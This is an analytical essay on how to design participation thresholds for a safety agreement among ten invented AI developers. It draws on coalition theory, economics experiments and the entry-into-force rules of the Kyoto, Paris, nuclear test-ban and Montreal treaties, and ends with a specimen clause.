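With these numbers, requiring all ten developers to sign does worse than an agreement with four free-riders. The best threshold is eight, narrowly ahead of nine. Requiring all ten is best only if each developer's chance of refusing is below about 2 percent, and it is hard to be that sure of ten separate companies. If the chance is 20 percent, the best threshold drops to seven.

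### Nine who would go ahead anyway

Missing the threshold probably wouldn't end the agreement, although the table assumes it would. If nine invented developers have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine can write a new agreement among themselves and get 5 each, instead of the 0 they would get by giving up. The tenth can see this in advance, so it refuses, because it gets 9 by refusing and 6.5 by signing.

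This makes the agreement less fragile but the threat behind it less credible. Each of the nine can also reason in the same way about the other eight, who would still get 3.5 each by going ahead. This continues until six developers remain. If one of them left, the other five would get −1 each by going ahead, so they really would give up.

Barrett built a theory on this point. Its main requirement is that a threat counts only if the parties, after a chance to talk again, would still want to carry it out as a group. Under that requirement, the number of signatories settles at the smallest worthwhile coalition, which is six in the invented example, even if the agreement specifies a higher number.

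Companies deal with each other year after year, so they could threaten to punish a defector later. If the punishment were for everyone to abandon the practice forever, the harshest option, no single company could gain by defecting. But once a defection had happened, all ten would prefer to forgive it and start again, so the threat is not believable. Barrett therefore tries a milder punishment, in which the defector makes amends by adopting the practice for one round while the other nine suspend it. In the invented example, each of the nine would get 1 during that round, from the defector's restraint, but 6.5 if they skipped the punishment, so they would skip it.

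Barrett's most discouraging result is that full participation is stable only when there is little to gain from it. If *c* in the invented example were 9 instead of 3.5, nine signatories would get −0.5 each and only a group of all ten would gain. The ten-of-ten threat would then be completely believable, but each signatory would gain 1 instead of 6.5. Barrett's earlier paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), had used two different models to reach a similar conclusion, that such agreements can achieve little when many countries share the resource.

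### Treaties are larger than the theory predicts

Some versions of the theory are even more pessimistic. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) works through a standard version in which countries choose how much to cut their emissions, and each further cut costs more than the last. Members of an agreement cut more when there are more of them, and no agreement with more than three members lasts. For example, with the benefit and cost terms both set to 1, a member of a four-country agreement gets a payoff of 4.5 if it stays and 6 if it leaves, because the other three keep cutting, though somewhat less. A member of a three-country agreement gets 2 whether it stays or leaves.

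Real treaties are often much larger than these models predict, and the missing factor may be the participation threshold. In the three-country result, a country loses little by leaving because the agreement shrinks slightly instead of ending. An AI agreement to slow research by some negotiable amount could easily have this weakness. An agreement is more stable if it covers a practice that a developer either follows or does not, and includes a clause that ends it if membership falls below a set number.

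*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) models countries that choose the threshold themselves. They first set the minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and then choose their policies. A partial coalition forms, and the threshold holds it together. The paper also explains why countries that don't intend to sign still vote for a threshold. In the invented example, an outsider gets 6 if a six-member agreement exists and 0 if none does, so it gains by helping the others bind themselves.

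Carraro and Barrett differ mainly over whether a group that has set a participation threshold can stick to it. Governments in a treaty often can, because changing the threshold means reopening the text and perhaps going back to national parliaments, and nine governments might not bother. Companies making a pledge are less likely to. Six companies agreed on the text of the White House accord at a lunch. Nine could agree on a new threshold just as quickly, and the tenth would know that when deciding whether to join.

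Harstad describes another way to make the threat believable. When an expected member stays away, the others sign only a short-term agreement and wait for that member to come back. Countries that expect to renegotiate soon also invest less in green technology, because a country that has already invested tends to end up with a tougher target. The absent country then gains less from free-riding, and larger coalitions can survive.

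Nine AI developers could copy this by adopting a practice for six months and then reopening the talks. A short term would not be enough by itself, because the tenth developer would still get 9 for those six months. The provisional version would also have to be worth less than 6.5 to an outsider. In the invented example, the nine would have to withhold more than a quarter of the benefit until the tenth joined, which would expose them to more risk too. That might be acceptable for a minor practice but hard to defend for a serious one.

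The number of possible members also matters, but theorists disagree about how. Barrett's 1994 result suggests that a large number is bad. Black, Levi and de Meza (1993), in *Creating a Good Atmosphere*, found that having many countries may improve the chances of a treaty with a minimum ratification level, and that the best level does not change much with circumstances. One reason could be that a larger pool makes it easier to fill a fixed number of places. In the invented example without competition, four signatories are enough. If each developer is as likely to be willing as not, a pool of five contains at least four willing developers 19 percent of the time, and a pool of ten does so 83 percent of the time. But most AI developers are rivals as well as possible members, and adding rivals raises the number of signatories needed. With *d* at 0.5, doubling the pool from ten developers to twenty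 raises the smallest worthwhile coalition from six to ten.

*Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) treats thresholds as a response to uncertainty about whether other states are willing to cooperate, since a threshold lets a state sign early without having to trust the others. Barrett points out that most treaties end up with more members than their thresholds require, which suggests that thresholds usually help members start together more than they deter free-riders. Helping AI developers start together would be useful in itself, because several may be willing to adopt a practice and be waiting only for a sign that the others are too.

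### What people do in the laboratory

The theory assumes that people sign whenever signing leaves them better off. Economists have tested this with students and small amounts of money, and found it only partly true.

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, put 72 people into groups of six for 20 rounds. In each round a participant could keep 10 units or give them up, and giving them up typically paid 4.5 to every member of the group. First the group voted on how many people had to join the coalition before anyone was bound, and the number with the most votes became the threshold. Then each person decided whether to join, with a running count on the screen of who had joined and who had refused.

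In half of the groups, every contribution helped, so it was best for all six members to join. These groups chose a threshold of six in 72 percent of rounds, and when they did, all six joined 95 percent of the time. They earned 87.5 percent of the maximum possible. McEvoy and colleagues compare this with three earlier experiments that had similar incentives but no thresholds, in which groups earned between 22 and 60.5 percent of the maximum.

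In the other groups, contributions after the third added no benefit, so the best outcome was for three people to join and the other three to free-ride. These groups chose a threshold of three in 59 of 120 rounds, but the coalition then formed only 28 times. It usually failed because someone whose signature was essential refused to sign. With equal payoffs, that person could get 13.5 by joining or 10 by refusing, and gave up 3.5 so that three other people would not get 23.5 each. In 18 of the 31 failures, the person who blocked the coalition had voted for a threshold of three a minute or two earlier.

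McEvoy and colleagues explain this as a dislike of inequality. If they are right, the threshold of six in the invented example may be too low, because signatories get 0.5 while outsiders get 6. Every signatory gains in the example, but a real chief executive may refuse to sign something that leaves four competitors so far ahead. The refusal need not be spiteful, since a company's position relative to its rivals affects whom it can hire and how much money it can raise. The smallest worthwhile coalition is therefore best treated as a lower limit, and a sensible drafter would set the threshold above it.

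A second experiment tested thresholds that the researchers imposed. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, put 196 students into groups of four for ten rounds, under one of three rules. If all four contributed everything they had, each received a payoff of 32. If three did so and the fourth gave nothing, the three got 24 each and the fourth got 44. If nobody contributed, each got 20.

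| Rule | Rounds in which a coalition formed | Rounds in which all four joined | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four must join | 57% | 57% | 13.6 |
| At least three must join | 44% | 9% | 9.3 |
| Four at first, then three if that fails | 53% | 35% | 12.4 |

The weaker rule did not produce more coalitions, even though it needs fewer people. The differences in the first column are small enough to be due to chance. The weaker rule did lead to smaller coalitions and lower contributions. Gerber and colleagues conclude that strict rules are best and that fears that they will fail are unwarranted.

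That goes too far for AI agreements. Under the strictest rule, groups of four students who all stood to gain still failed to agree in 43 percent of rounds. They could try again a few minutes later, whereas a failed agreement among AI developers might take years to revive. The students also had no lawyers, shareholders or governments to answer to.

The third rule is the most useful for a drafter because it comes close to testing the problem of the nine who would go ahead anyway. Participants knew that if four-of-four failed, they would get a second chance with three. Full coalitions formed in 35 percent of rounds, compared with 57 percent under strict unanimity. The prospect of a fallback therefore seems to weaken a unanimity rule, as Barrett's theory predicts, though the statistical evidence for the drop is weak. But the fallback also produced agreement in some rounds that would otherwise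 have failed, and average contributions were not significantly lower than under strict unanimity. If the signatories are likely to fall back on a smaller agreement anyway, writing the fallback into the text may do little harm.

In the first experiment, unanimity succeeded 95 percent of the time when groups had voted for a six-of-six rule. In the second, where the researchers imposed a four-of-four rule, it succeeded 57 percent of the time. Participants in the first experiment could also see the count rise as others joined, whereas the students in the second decided simultaneously, without seeing each other's choices. A comparison across two different studies proves little, but developers could easily copy both features of the first experiment by negotiating the threshold themselves and then signing in public, one after another.

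The two studies differ on how much people mind free-riders. Gerber and colleagues found that three people cooperated while a fourth free-rode in 35 percent of rounds under the weaker rule, and judged that most of their students did not mind inequality very much. Both samples are small. The first experiment had only twelve groups, which stayed together throughout, so a few stubborn people could have affected the results a lot. McEvoy's team later repeated it with groups that changed from round to round, and people still often blocked coalitions that would have paid them.

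### How far this carries over to AI

Barrett warns against carelessly applying the theory to companies. Where the law allows companies to cooperate, they can sign a contract that a court can enforce. That would help against detected cheating. It would not help much against nine companies going ahead without the tenth, because a court does not stop companies from jointly replacing one contract with another. Where the law forbids cooperation, companies may be unable to negotiate openly at all, but this could strengthen a high threshold. If antitrust law lets ten developers meet once under government supervision, but does not let nine of them meet again to write a smaller deal, the threat to abandon the whole agreement if one refuses to join becomes more believable.

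AI also has few players, particularly if governments negotiate for their companies. Suppose two governments each represent five of the ten invented developers. Five signatories alone would get −1 each, so neither government would go ahead without the other. Each knows that if it refuses, its companies will get 0 each instead of 6.5. Full participation is therefore stable, although ten separate companies could not sustain it. This result depends on how the developers are divided between the governments. If one government represents seven, those seven gain 2 each by acting alone, and the other three get 7 each by staying out but 6.5 by joining. A treaty between two governments therefore looks most promising when neither side can make the practice worthwhile alone.

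A bigger change to the model is to drop the assumption that each adopter adds the same amount of safety. That assumption suits accidents of limited size, such as the Hugging Face attack, but not a disaster that a single reckless developer could inflict on everyone, such as the takeover of much of the internet that worries Amodei. Suppose that each developer outside the agreement has a fixed chance of causing such a disaster and that signatories have none. The next table scales the benefit so that full participation is still worth 10 to each developer, before costs.

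| Signatories (invented example) | Benefit if each adds 1 | Benefit if each outsider has a 10% chance of causing disaster | Benefit if each outsider has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 7 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 8 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With the same costs as before, the smallest worthwhile coalition rises from six developers to seven in the 10 percent case and to nine in the 50 percent case. The last few developers to join matter far more than the first few. In the 50 percent case, the tenth developer would choose to join once nine had signed, because it would get 6.5 by joining and 5 by staying out.

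If the benefit came only when all ten joined, nine signatories would get −4 each. They would not go ahead without the tenth, so the threat to abandon the practice under a ten-of-ten rule would be credible, and a developer that stayed out would get no benefit from the others. The threshold should therefore depend on what the practice is meant to prevent. A moderate threshold captures much of the benefit for contained accidents and is easier to reach. If one developer can cause a disaster alone, a low threshold provides little protection, and a high one is more credible than Barrett's theory would normally imply.

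In this second case a developer can still veto the agreement, and it may well be one with little reason to join. The model assumes that all ten developers agree about the danger, but the developer most likely to cause a disaster is probably one that thinks a disaster unlikely. It sees little benefit in the agreement, so the threat of losing that benefit does not persuade it to join. No choice of threshold will bring it in, and the drafter needs penalties or some other pressure from outside the agreement.

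Finally, real developers are unequal. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2014) shows that a country with enough bargaining power can secure a threshold that leaves it free to stay out, even though full participation would be more efficient. In the invented example, a powerful developer that persuades the others to accept nine-of-ten, and is then the one left outside, gets 9 instead of 6.5. Weaker parties seem to understand this. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), a survey of delegates to the climate negotiations, found that small countries with little bargaining power tended to prefer large membership requirements. If the strongest AI developer proposes a threshold slightly below full membership, the others should ask whether it plans to sign.

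When developers are unequal, the number of signatories needed also depends on which developers sign. Suppose, again without competition, that one hypothetical developer is far ahead, so its restraint is worth 3 to everyone, while each other developer's is still worth 1. If the leader and any one other developer sign, they get 3 + 1 − 3.5 = 0.5 each. Two signatories are therefore enough if one of them is the leader, but otherwise it still takes four.

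## Choosing whom to count and wording the clause

When developers differ this much, the number of signatories is a poor guide to how much an agreement will improve safety. The clause can instead require signatories to hold a certain share of some quantity, such as compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. It can also name the developers that must join, or require the participation of every developer whose best model is within a set number of months of the frontier. Treaties have used numbers, shares and lists. None seems to have used a capability test that changes as the technology advances, though one list began as a test of capability.

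### How Russia came to decide Kyoto's fate

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, or given their final national consent. These had to include industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 (Douma and Ratsiborinskaya, *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol*). The earlier Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals also combined a minimum number of countries with a minimum share of the relevant total.

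Every share rule has a spare margin, which is the total share of the parties still willing to join minus the share required. A party whose share is larger than the margin can block the agreement alone. While every industrialised country was willing, Kyoto's margin was 100 − 55 = 45 points, so the United States, with 36.1 percent, could not block it alone. After the United States rejected the treaty in March 2001, the margin was 63.9 − 55 = 8.9 points. Of the remaining countries, only Russia, with 17.4 percent, had more than 8.9, so Russia became the only one that could block the treaty by itself, although the text had not changed.

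Russia took advantage of the fact that the Kyoto Protocol could not enter into force without it. In May 2004 President Putin said that the European Union had made concessions on Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, and that Russia would therefore speed up ratification. Russia ratified in November, and the treaty entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption. Yet the treaty required Russia only to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level. By 1999 they were 38 percent below that level, so Russia even had surplus permits to sell. A party that gains from an agreement can still demand concessions for joining if it knows the others need it.

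The average target also loosened from 96.6 percent of 1990 emissions to 101 percent after talks in Marrakesh in late 2001, according to McLean and Stone in *The Kyoto Protocol*. The 55 percent rule probably explains only part of this change, because they found no sign in their statistical analysis that countries with harder ratification fights at home won looser targets.

Kyoto's shares were also out of date. Russia had a large share because of Soviet-era industry that had since collapsed, and by 2003 it produced only 6 percent of the world's carbon dioxide. China produced 16 percent, but its emissions did not count because the share test covered only industrialised countries.

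The Paris Agreement of December 2015 used a similar double rule, requiring 55 parties and an estimated 55 percent of emissions, but it counted the whole world's emissions. No country produces close to 45 percent of those, so none could block the agreement alone. By 21 September 2016, 60 parties had joined, but they represented only 47.5 percent of emissions (United Nations, 2016). The European Union and several of its members joined two weeks later, bringing the total to 74 parties and 58.82 percent, according to the World Resources Institute's *Paris Agreement Clears Final Hurdle to Begin New Era*. The agreement was in force by 4 November, less than eleven months after its adoption. The wider base helped, but joining was also easy because each country wrote its own pledge.

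Both treaties met the required number of parties before the required share, so the number requirement hardly mattered. It would matter more in AI, where three or four companies could meet a large share requirement by themselves.

### Forty-four names

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Of the 188 states that have signed it, 179 have ratified it, but after thirty years it is still not in force because all 44 states named in the treaty must ratify it first. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) lists the nine whose ratification is missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but have not ratified. Russia ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

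The 44 are the states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The negotiators applied this capability test once and then fixed the list. The Pacific state of Tonga ratified in 2026 (*Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*, published by CTBTO, the organisation preparing the treaty's monitoring system). Because Tonga is not among the 44, its ratification did not bring the treaty closer to entry into force.

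A rule like this should put strong pressure on a holdout only when everyone else has joined, because only then is its decision pivotal. If Egypt ratified tomorrow, eight states would still be missing and the treaty would not enter into force, so Egypt gives up very little by waiting. Some of the missing states have tied their decision to the American one. Egypt also wants progress on nuclear disarmament, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. The test ban needs nine bargains, some of them between enemies, whereas Kyoto was short of only one country, and the Europeans could strike a bargain with it.

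The holdouts also get most of the benefit already. Every signatory has obeyed the ban, and only North Korea has tested since 1998. This restraint is good for the world, but it removes the threat that is supposed to make the last states join. It is also less secure than a treaty in force. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing.

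The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Keeping India on that list was an avoidable mistake, because India blocked consensus on the final draft in August 1996 and voted against it at the United Nations in September. A drafter should not name a developer that has already refused to join, unless the agreement would be worthless without it.

### Ten unequal developers

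The next table gives the ten invented developers different sizes and capability lags.

| Invented developer | Country | Share of compute | Share of revenue | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 30% | 40% | 0 |
| 2 | United States | 24% | 32% | 1 |
| 3 | United States | 18% | 14% | 2 |
| 4 | United States | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| 5 | United States | 6% | 3% | 8 |
| 6 | China | 4% | 2% | 3 |
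| 7 | China | 3% | 1% | 4 |
| 8 | China | 2% | 1% | 7 |
| 9 | France | 2% | 1% | 9 |
| 10 | United States | 1% | 1% | 12 |

Suppose the drafter is choosing among five clauses: any eight of the ten developers, 75 percent of compute, 75 percent of revenue, a list naming developers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, or every developer within six months of the frontier.

| Who refuses (invented example) | Eight of ten | 75% of compute | 75% of revenue | Named list | Within six months |
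|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | Starts | Starts | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 3 or 4 | Starts | Starts | Starts | Blocked | Blocked |
| 6 | Starts | Starts | Starts | Blocked | Blocked |
| 7 | Starts | Starts | Starts | Starts | Blocked |
| 5, 8, 9 or 10 | Starts | Starts | Starts | Starts | Starts |
| 6, 7 and 8 together | Blocked | Starts | Starts | Blocked | Blocked |

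No single developer can block the number rule, but eight developers can satisfy it without developers 1 and 2, which have 54 percent of the compute. The smaller companies would then pay for a safety practice that the two largest ignored.

Under the compute rule, only developer 1 can block the agreement at the outset. But if developer 2 refuses to join, the others hold 76 percent, one point above the requirement. Every remaining developer except the smallest can then block the agreement, including developers 8 and 9 with 2 percent each. Kyoto had the same problem in a milder form. If the requirement is lowered to 60 percent, no developer can block the agreement alone at the outset, and only developers 1 and 3 gain a veto if developer 2 refuses. In general, the largest party has no veto at the outset if the required share is no higher than 100 percent minus that party's share, which is 70 percent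 here.

Revenue is the easiest of these quantities to audit, and it reflects which developers have the most business to lose. But a developer that gives its models away may earn little from a model that millions of people run. In the invented example, developers 1, 2 and 3 satisfy the revenue rule by themselves, and the three Chinese developers together account for 4 percent of revenue.

With a list of named developers, everyone knows from the first day whose signature is missing, and no one has to measure anything. But any of the five developers on the list can keep the agreement from taking effect by refusing to sign, and the list will go out of date.

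The capability test gives six developers a veto, but which developers it covers can change from month to month. If developer 6 releases nothing for four months, its lag grows from three months to seven and the agreement no longer requires that developer's signature. The developer might do this on purpose by keeping a finished model private. The result also depends on which tests are used, as the October change to Artificial Analysis's index showed. If all six covered developers paused for seven months while the other four kept up their old pace, even developer 10 would trail by only five months, and the rule would require ten signatures instead of six. If the test is reapplied over time, an agreement that slows the leaders could keep making its own threshold harder to meet.

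### Compute leaves China out and capability brings it in

The real figures differ between compute and capability in much the same way. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study by the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the compute at Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images to work out how much power the chips inside could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips those were. The buildings in operation had the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90 percent range 36,000 to 141,000). That is roughly 7 percent of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, and even the top of the range is only about 12 percent.

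Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts total American compute at roughly seven times China's. If the two countries held all the world's compute, American developers would have about 87.5 percent of it and could meet any compute-share requirement up to that level without a Chinese signatory. This will probably not change soon, because Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce only about a twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia.

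A capability test gives the opposite answer. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, while Moonshot is 93 days behind on Raschka's scores. On either estimate, a clause requiring signatures from every developer within nine months of the frontier would need at least one from a Chinese developer. With a six-month limit, the result would depend on which estimate was used, so the clause should specify one.

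So the choice of unit largely determines whether an agreement can start without China, and drafters should choose with that in mind. Compute is the better unit where the danger grows with the number of AI agents running at once, as in a large attack by agents across the internet. Capability is better where a single capable enough model could do the damage, because a developer with little compute could then cause it even if everyone else held back.

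### Who does the measuring

Developers that report their own figures can skew them in their own favour. Under the nuclear test ban, a technical secretariat collects and analyses the data, and a separate council of 51 member states decides what to do about a suspected breach. The treaty text, in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), also requires the organisation to request only the information it needs and to keep it confidential. AI companies would insist on something similar before letting anyone inspect their training runs.

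How much access the measurer needs depends on the unit. Accountants can check revenue. Satellite images can give a rough estimate of compute, but the top of Epoch's range for Horinger is almost four times the bottom, so a measurement of 76 percent for the signatories against a requirement of 75 would be open to dispute. The clause should also specify whether compute belongs to the company that owns it or the one that uses it, because Huawei owns Horinger's chips but the site probably serves many customers. Capability is the hardest to check, because the measurer needs access to models that are not on sale.

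Money should not be the obstacle. The test-ban organisation costs about $140 million a year, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capital cost of that one data center at $6.4 billion.

The measurer should probably publish each developer's share before signing opens. The drawback is that every holdout will learn how much its signature would count toward the threshold, but in an industry this small, holdouts can work that out anyway.

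### Latecomers and subsidiaries

A fixed list of developers soon goes out of date because new companies keep entering the field. But if the list keeps changing, a new company can push participation back below a threshold that the others had already met. A sensible compromise is to fix the list when signing opens and let latecomers join without changing the count. If the agreement doesn't take effect and the parties try again, they would draw up a new list.

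The clause also needs a rule for counting corporate groups. When the European Union and its fifteen members ratified Kyoto together, only the members' ratifications counted towards entry into force, as *List of Kyoto Protocol signatories* notes. Without such a rule, one AI company could count three times towards the threshold by signing through three subsidiaries. It could also sign through its sales company and leave the unit that trains models outside the agreement. Reports already differ on whether xAI or SpaceX signed the White House accord, and if an agreement imposed a costly duty, a dispute over which company was bound could end up in court.

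Mergers raise the reverse problem. If two signatories merge, membership falls by one even though nobody has abandoned the practice, so the merger should not end the agreement.

### A deadline for signatures

The test ban has no deadline for entering into force, but if it was not in force after three years, its members could hold conferences to speed up the process. At the fourteenth, in 2025, they expressed regret that the missing nuclear-weapon states had made no tangible progress since 2023 (CTBT Article XIV Conference, 2025).

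An AI agreement could instead provide that signatures lapse if the threshold hasn't been met within a set period, such as a year. Early signatories then know how long they might be waiting, and the agreement doesn't take effect after the technology it describes is outdated. A deadline also gives holdouts a date by which to decide, but it puts limited pressure on them because the willing developers can sign a new agreement as soon as the signatures lapse.

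On the other hand, a developer that wants the agreement to fail only has to stay out of it for the year. And if the test ban had lapsed in 1999, the world would have lost a good deal, because its members had begun to build something useful before it was in force.

### Duties that start at once

Within two months of the test ban opening for signature, its signatories set up a commission to prepare for its entry into force. By the end of 2025, the commission had certified 293 of a planned 321 monitoring stations, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The network detected all of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Monitoring, which constrains states less than the ban would, has worked for decades even though the ban is not yet in force.

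AI developers could copy this. They could report how they reward their models' reasoning notes, disclose compute and admit inspectors. These steps are a small burden compared with giving up performance, and a developer can take them before its rivals join. They also help against secret cheating, which a threshold cannot deter. Inspectors are more likely to catch the first cheater if they start work before developers have to give up performance.

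The risk is that the less demanding duties become the whole agreement. Companies can point to the inspectors and reports, public pressure fades, and no one pushes for the remaining signatures. The test ban also offers some support for this worry, since its good record makes the nine missing ratifications look less urgent. Even so, it seems better to have its monitoring stations than to go without them.

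### Release, and how to abuse it

A developer may refuse to sign because it fears an outsider will overtake it while it is holding back. A release clause can address this fear by suspending the duty to hold back if an outsider's model passes a stated capability level. The clause may also restrain outsiders a little. In the invented example, outsiders do well as long as the signatories hold back, so an outsider just below the level has a reason to stay there, or at least to appear to.

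Release makes the agreement more fragile. If each outsider independently has a 10 percent chance of passing the level in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent with two outsiders and 34 percent with four. A low threshold therefore makes release more likely as well as leaving more free-riders.

The test ban's exit clause is broad. Once the treaty is in force, a state will be able to leave on six months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have "jeopardized its supreme interests". An episode from 2025 suggests what could go wrong. On 30 October President Trump announced that the United States would test again, and days later he said in an interview that other countries were testing constantly. The following week the admiral in charge of American nuclear forces said that neither China nor Russia was doing so. An AI company could release itself from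 its commitment in the same way, by announcing that a rival had passed the level and refusing to show its evidence.

Independent certification deals with that, but other abuses are harder to notice. A signatory that wants to be released from its commitments could sell an outsider compute, invest in it or license it a model, then claim release when the outsider passes the level. An outsider could exaggerate its test scores to attract investors and trigger an unnecessary release. A signatory could also prepare a large training run in advance and start it the day the release begins.

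The clause should also release signatories only as far as the reason for release justifies. Like the clauses in companies' own policies, it should lift safeguards against misuse but not those against accidents. A six-month notice period is twice as long as Moonshot's measured lag, so an AI agreement needs one closer to 30 days.

### A specimen clause

The following clause is invented. It covers the practice of not rewarding a model's reasoning notes, and its figures suit the ten invented developers.

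> 1. A frontier developer is one whose best model was no more than twelve months behind the best model available on the day this agreement opened for signature. The registrar publishes the list of frontier developers on that day.

This clause uses capability to decide which developers count, then fixes the list, as the test ban did. All ten hypothetical developers qualify. The registrar is an independent body, and an annex would have to name the tests it uses and give it access to unreleased models.

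> 2. A company and everything it controls count as one developer, and its signature binds them all.

A lawyer would want the clause to define corporate control so that one company can't count as several signatories or train its models in a unit that has not signed.

> 3. From the day it signs, each signatory reports to the registrar how it rewards its models' reasoning notes, and lets the registrar's inspectors check.

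This is the cheap duty, and it depends on nobody else.

> 4. Signatories stop rewarding reasoning notes 30 days after the registrar certifies that at least seven frontier developers have signed and that together they use at least 60 percent of all frontier developers' compute.

Seven is one more than the smallest worthwhile coalition in the equal-sized version of the example. No single refusal can block the clause, but it cannot take effect if developers 1 and 2 both refuse. The clause is most vulnerable to the Chinese developers, 6, 7 and 8. If all three stay out, exactly seven developers remain and each has a veto. A drafter who expects this could write six, which removes the vetoes but leaves an agreement that is barely worthwhile for its members.

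> 5. If line 4 has not taken effect within twelve months, signatures lapse for line 4 but not for line 3.

A holdout can wait until the burdensome duty expires, but the inspections will remain in place. Those still willing can then sign again, with a new list of required participants and perhaps a lower threshold.

> 6. A developer that reaches the frontier later may sign at any time. Line 4 no longer applies if fewer than seven signatories remain, but a merger between signatories does not reduce the count.

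The lapse rule keeps members pivotal when there are only seven. It leaves out compute because otherwise an outsider could end the agreement by building more data centers.

> 7. Two thirds of signatories may suspend line 4 for up to 90 days if the registrar certifies that an outsider's model has exceeded the level in the annex and that no signatory supplied the outsider with compute, money or a model.

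Companies will like this line least, since each would prefer to judge for itself. The vote makes a self-serving release harder, and the time limit means the duty returns unless signatories vote again. Safety gives little reason to allow any release here, because the practice mainly guards against accidents. The line is included because some developers might not sign without it, and the drafter should remove it if enough developers would.

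## How the Montreal Protocol drew in outsiders

The specimen clause settles when signatories start and stop, but it does little to make an outsider want to join. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, combined a participation threshold with penalties for staying out, and members later added money for joining. The treaty now has 198 members, nearly every state in the world.

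Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and electronics factories, drift upwards and destroy it. They do the same damage wherever they are released, so a country that kept using them could free-ride on other countries' cuts. The 1987 protocol required members to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998 and to freeze consumption of three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

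Giving up CFCs looked expensive at the time. More than $128 billion of installed equipment relied on them, and industries all argued that they had no acceptable alternative, according to *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

### Two thirds of consumption

*Article 16*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, set the treaty to take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 states had ratified it and together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the chemicals. If the ratifying states had fallen short on that day, the treaty would have taken effect 90 days after they met both conditions. They met both in time, less than sixteen months after the treaty's adoption.

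A two-thirds rule allows users with up to 33 percent of consumption to stay out. Among the twenty large users whose 1986 consumption the OECD lists, the United States accounted for 32 percent of the total and the European Community for 30 percent, so neither quite had a veto. If the United States had refused, the other nineteen would have held only 68 percent, and almost all of them would have had to join.

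The rule could be met without any developing country. China accounted for about 4 percent of the same total and India for 0.2 percent, although the two had nearly 40 percent of the world's people, many of whom would soon be able to afford a refrigerator. As with Kyoto, the shares were based on past data. The treaty could start promptly without China and India, but they would have to join for it to succeed for long.

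### Four steps against outsiders

Trade measures are limits that an agreement places on trade with non-signatories. The Montreal Protocol's are in UNEP's *Article 4*, and the original text provided for four main steps.

| Trade with outsiders | Date in the treaty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Importing the chemicals | Banned within a year of entry into force | Ban began in January 1990 |
| Exporting the chemicals | Banned from January 1993, for developing-country members only | Members extended the ban to everyone |
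| Importing products that contain them | List due within three years, ban a year after it took effect | List took effect in May 1992 |
| Importing products made with them | Decision on feasibility due within five years | Members dropped the idea in 1993 |

Rich members at first faced an accounting rule instead of the export ban. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to outsiders. For example, a member that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to an outsider would have counted 80 tonnes of consumption before 1993 and 100 afterwards. Exporting countries therefore had a reason to persuade their customers to join. Amendments agreed in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 banned these exports outright.

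The product list covered car air conditioning, refrigerators, most aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and some ingredients of plastic foam. Members never drew up lists for the chemicals they added later. They expected to phase those out before a product ban could start, and the main producers had joined by then.

The fourth step would have affected the widest range of products, because manufacturers used CFCs to make everything from electronics to flash-frozen food. But a solvent used to clean a circuit board leaves nothing that a customs officer could find. The treaty's technical panel reported in 1993 that detecting traces in other products would cost far more than the benefit to the ozone layer justified. Members accepted this at a meeting in Bangkok but asked the panel to review the question periodically.

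Members also had to discourage exports of technology for making or using the chemicals, and could not offer new subsidies or credits for equipment that would help outsiders produce them. Equipment for recycling the chemicals or developing substitutes was exempt.

A state outside the treaty could avoid the import bans without joining. Members could keep buying from it if they found at a meeting that it fully complied with the limits and it had submitted data showing this. The penalty therefore targeted use of the chemicals, and a state that objected to the treaty for an unrelated reason could avoid the penalty by complying. A penalty for use is also easier to defend than a penalty for refusing to sign.

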